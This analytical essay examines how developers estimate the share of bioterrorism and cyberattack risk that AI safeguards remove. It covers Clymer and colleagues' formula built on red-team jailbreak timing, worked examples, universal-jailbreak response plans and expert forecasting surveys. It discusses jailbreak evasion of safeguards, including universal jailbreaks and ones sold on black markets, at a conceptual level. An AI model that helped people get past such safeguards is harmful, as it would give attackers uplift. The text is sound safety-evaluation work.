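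The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. Red teamers then try to get those answers, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards.

Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. It tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. The developer bases the penalty on how long a second red team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

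Measuring time is meant to show whether safeguards slow novices down so much that they give up. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### The formulas

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
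| *D* | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of the time *t* that people put into an attempt before stopping | Expert judgement |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| *p*₁(*t*) | The same chance with the unguarded assistant | Expert judgement and tests of the model's abilities |
| *p*₂(*t*) | The same chance with the guarded assistant | Calculated from *p*₁, *Q* and *E* |
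| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant | Expert judgement and tests of the model's abilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Red team |

The yearly risk without the assistant is

*R*₀ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and the yearly risk with the guarded assistant is

*R*₂ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

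The integral runs over all times from zero upwards. It gives the average chance of success, accounting for some people persisting longer than others. The guarded assistant adds a risk of *R*₂ − *R*₀.

The last formula brings in the red team's results:

*p*₂(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r* ÷ *Q*)

Suppose a novice needs 120 answers and makes two requests a day. With an unguarded assistant, that takes 60 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, *E*(120) is 60 days. The novice then needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success that an unguarded assistant would have given after 60.

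The paper's formula for *R*₀ contains a misprint. It has *p*₁, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, where the paper's definitions require *p*₀. As printed, it subtracts the risk of an unguarded assistant from the risk of a guarded one, so the result could never be above zero and every guarded assistant would appear harmless.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year and persist for 60 days on average. Their persistence follows an exponential distribution, so the share still trying after *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). An attempt has a 5% chance of success if the person persists for the time needed, and no chance otherwise. The distribution includes some people who stop within two weeks, whom Clymer and colleagues don't count, but they don't affect the result. Let *D* be 1, so that the formulas count successes.

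| | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 5.0% | 0.025 |
| Unguarded assistant | 60 | 36.8% | 0.184 |
| Guarded assistant | 120 | 13.5% | 0.068 |

For example, the calculation for the guarded assistant is 10 × 0.05 × e^(−120/60) = 0.068 successes a year, or about one every 15 years. This compares with about one every five years with the unguarded assistant and one every 40 years with no assistant.

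The unguarded assistant adds 0.184 − 0.025 = 0.159 successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.068 − 0.025 = 0.043. The safeguards therefore remove

(0.184 − 0.068) ÷ (0.184 − 0.025) ≈ 73%

of the added risk. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage from each success, because both cancel out. That is convenient, since nobody knows either number well.

### How long people persist

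Persistence does not cancel out. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the average.

| Average persistence | No assistant | Unguarded | Guarded | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 88% |
| 60 days | 0.025 | 0.184 | 0.068 | 73% |
| 120 days | 0.112 | 0.303 | 0.184 | 62% |
| 240 days | 0.236 | 0.389 | 0.303 | 56% |

The share of the added risk that safeguards remove falls slowly as people persist longer, and it would never drop below half, because the safeguards add back 60 of the 120 days that the assistant saves. The remaining added risk, which a developer using this method compares with a threshold, changes much more. It is 0.008 successes a year if people persist for 30 days on average and 0.072, about nine times as many, if they persist for 120.

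Even the correct average time before people give up would not be enough to estimate how much risk safeguards remove. If everyone gave up after exactly 60 days, the average in the original example, safeguards would remove all of the added risk. If two-thirds gave up after 20 days and one-third after 140, the average would still be 60 days, but safeguards would remove none of the added risk, because the first group would fail even with an unguarded assistant and the second would succeed as often with safeguards as without.

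The paper leaves experts on the threat to estimate this distribution. They have little evidence, because few people have attempted such an attack and those who have are not representative of those who might.

### One jailbreak or one for every request

The result also depends on how evasion time builds up. In the example, novices lose half a day on every request. If they could instead spend one day finding a universal jailbreak and then use it for everything, they would need 61 days rather than 60, and the safeguards would remove about 2% of the added risk. One day seems plausible, at least for experts, because the UK AI Security Institute's specialists needed about 7 hours to get past the safeguards of some models.

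Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer deals with this by retraining its models every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has detected. If a novice had to find a new jailbreak after each update, evading the safeguards would again take many days. In this risk model, how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks can matter more than how hard the first one is to find.

People's skill at jailbreaking varies too. If half of novices got past the safeguards at once and the other half needed 120 days, the average would still be 60 days, but the safeguards would remove only 50% of the added risk. A developer that put only the red team's average into the formula would miss this, which is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each person, as Clymer and colleagues do. FAR.AI's jailbreak prices would not fit into the formula directly because they measure the dollar cost of an automated search, not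 a novice's time.

### Barriers other than time

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they say a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume that success takes at least two weeks, that the number of attempts stays constant, that attempts are independent, that safeguards don't change what novices ask, and that requests beyond a fixed daily number bring little benefit. The sixth and most questionable assumption is that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

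An assistant may also help people do things they could not have done however much time they had, for example by pointing out a mistake they would never have noticed. Suppose that anyone who gets its help, with or without safeguards, has a 10% chance of success instead of 5%. The safeguards then remove 68% of the added risk, not much less than before, but the added risk that remains is 2.6 times as large as before.

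AI may also encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled to 20 with or without safeguards, the safeguards would again remove 68%. If the safeguards discouraged the extra people from starting, so that attempts stayed at 10, they would remove 88%. The paper's model does not include this kind of deterrence, though it was one of the more likely reasons that warnings reduced searches for child abuse material.

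*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a different model, which does not include time. Its six quantities are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the effect of law enforcement and other obstacles, the share who would try, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

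Righetti considers a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of people who could engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newly capable people don't have a doctorate in laboratory biology. Righetti assumes that people without one are less likely to try, but that AI would double the share of them who do.

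These estimates are of the risk before any safeguards, so they can't replace the 73%, but they give an idea of how uncertain the inputs are. Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. If the risk with the AI were 13%, a safeguard could remove most of the added risk and still leave more than 0.15%, the total risk at the low end of the range.

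### Other models in the formula

The calculation compares the guarded assistant with a world in which the developer releases nothing. But novices in that world might have access to other AI models. If an open-weight model let them finish in 90 days, expected successes without the developer's assistant would be 0.112 a year rather than 0.025.

A novice who faces 120 days with the guarded assistant would sensibly choose the open-weight model. Expected successes with the guarded assistant available would therefore also be 0.112 a year, and the developer could correctly say that its assistant adds no risk. But the safeguards would be preventing only 0.072 successes a year (0.184 minus 0.112), rather than the 0.116 in the original example.

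The formula for *p*₂ assumes instead that novices keep using the guarded assistant however slow it becomes, so very strong safeguards would appear to make the world safer than if the assistant didn't exist. A simple correction is to let each novice take whichever route is faster, which would bring displacement into the model.

### Responding to a universal jailbreak

Pre-release red-team results can go out of date within days, because far more people attack a public model than a test version. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer follow three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to the jailbreaks circulating online. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

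To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. An attempt takes a long time even with an unguarded assistant, so the extra successes come only gradually.

In the worked example, suppose a universal jailbreak lets everyone evade the safeguards without effort, and the developer fixes it after 30 days. During that month, people who are partway through an attempt progress twice as fast as usual. Across all attempts that overlap with that month, the jailbreak adds about 0.012 expected successes, compared with 0.068 in a normal year with safeguards. If the developer never fixed it, expected successes would rise to 0.184 per year.

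One weakness of the plan is that the developer has to find out about the jailbreak, and someone planning an attack has good reason to keep it secret. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. This should help it find the ones that are for sale.

A novice could also ask for months' worth of instructions while the jailbreak works and use them after the developer has fixed it. The model excludes this by treating extra requests on the same day as being of little use. That may be true of troubleshooting, since people can't ask about a failed experiment before it fails, but it is less plausible for general instructions. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that news of a jailbreak prompts people to start an attempt.

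Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if an attacker could cause great harm within days. This is a serious limitation for cyberattacks, because an AI agent in RAND's later test completed each practice attack in under an hour. The harm could be done before the developer learned that its safeguards had failed.

The paper calls its formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argues that an uncertain model is generally better than none. The worked example partly supports this. Developers can't use it to determine how much risk safeguards remove, but they can use it to identify which unknowns matter most. Some of those can be measured, such as the time between a jailbreak's appearance and its fix.

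### A survey of experts

The other estimate comes from a survey, not a formula. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Everyone estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised the estimate for various hypothetical advances in AI and protective measures.

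The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives these medians for the experts:

| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protective measures | 0.4% |

On these figures, the protective measures remove

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

of the risk that AI adds. The institute says that the measures also brought the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI enabled a tenth of non-experts to make the virus.

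The 89% is approximate. If the 0.4% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Each of the three numbers is also the median of a separate set of answers, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another. Perhaps few of the experts would have given 89% themselves.

### What the 89% includes

The measures in the survey went well beyond AI safeguards. For AI, governments would require the most advanced models to have closed weights, and companies would protect those models against jailbreaks. Companies that make DNA and similar molecules to order would also have a legal duty to check who their customers were and whether an order looked suspicious. In July 2025, according to TIME, no law required these companies to screen the genetic sequences that customers sent.

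The fall to 0.4% is the expected effect of both parts together, so it would be wrong to credit it to AI safeguards. Many different splits would produce the same total. If the two parts worked independently and equally well, each would remove about two-thirds of the added risk by itself, since one-third of one-third leaves 11%. But if the AI measures removed only 30% and DNA screening removed 85%, the remaining risk would be

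0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11

which is again 11%. A refusal that prevents a third of the harm and one that prevents two-thirds are both compatible with the experts' combined forecast.

Screening would also stop people who don't use AI, which complicates the calculation further. If it cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 percentage points of the remaining 0.4%, and the measures would have removed 79% of AI's added risk instead of 89%.

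Even the AI part combines two different policies. Jailbreak protection makes a company's own model harder to misuse, which raises *b* (the share blocked) in the formula for the reduction in misuse. A rule on closed weights prevents users from switching to a model without protection, which lowers *d* (displacement). Developers control only jailbreak protection. Powerful open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are now available, so the closed-weights condition isn't met, and no developer can cite the survey as an estimate of what its own filters achieve.

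The experts also answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Most of the evidence about how well current safeguards resist attack is more recent. They had to guess both how much risk an effective safeguard would remove and how effective "anti-jailbreaking measures" would be.

### The forecasters' record

Nobody will be able to tell for a long time whether the annual risk of such an epidemic is closer to 0.3% or 1.25%. The chance of a decade without one is 97% at the lower estimate and 88% at the higher, so ten years without one would do little to show which estimate is better.

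Forecasts about Active Site's laboratory trial were much easier to score. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the trial's results were known, the respondents predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
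|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Knowledge of the subject apparently didn't help, since the virologists were furthest from the actual success rates. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But the virologists also expected the smallest relative gain from AI, which was the closest estimate to the actual gain. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are uncertain because the groups were small.

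Chance could explain part of the error. The result without AI is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the overall forecast of 12% may have been reasonable. The result with AI is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. But the trial was too small to rule out the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The summary of their post says that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but the detailed figures show that only 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered theirs, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

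A small change may have been the right response, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Many human-caused outbreaks would also not involve misuse. Parry and colleagues' definition includes accidental releases, which safeguards against misuse are not designed to prevent.

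The forecasters disagreed with one another far more than they changed their minds. In the first round, a quarter put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The gap between 0.3% and 0.4% in the earlier survey, which makes the protective measures look almost completely effective, is tiny by comparison. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. They may have learned something, but people also tend to move towards a group's view when they see it.

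### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have underestimated AI as well as overestimated it, so readers can't simply discount their figures. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert said the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

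In a separate survey in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI had improved faster on other benchmarks, too, than most forecasters expected in the near term. So forecasters have underestimated how well models do on tests and been too confident that novices could turn that ability into laboratory work. Estimates of how much risk safeguards remove depend on both judgements, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

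The o3 result also provides a rough test of the 1.5% forecast. If the experts had meant it literally, estimates of the risk in 2028 should have risen about fivefold once AI passed the virology test. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters several months later, the median estimate before they learned the trial's results was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. This doesn't prove the first forecast was wrong, because they surveyed a different mix of people and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. But it suggests that people's answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what they will believe when the event happens. The forecast that protective measures would reduce the risk to 0.4% also answers a "what if" question, so it may have the same weakness.

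The estimates from Righetti's model are similar in size to the survey's, but they offer little independent support for it because Righetti helped to conduct the survey and used some of its data. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their ranges were also very wide.

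The 89% estimate depends on predicting how well safeguards work, and none of these forecasts tested anyone's ability to do that. A test would be fairly easy to arrange. Before a developer opens its next jailbreak bounty, forecasters could predict how many hours participants will need to find a universal jailbreak and how long the developer will take to fix it. They would have their scores within months, and the developer could put the same two numbers into Clymer and colleagues' model.
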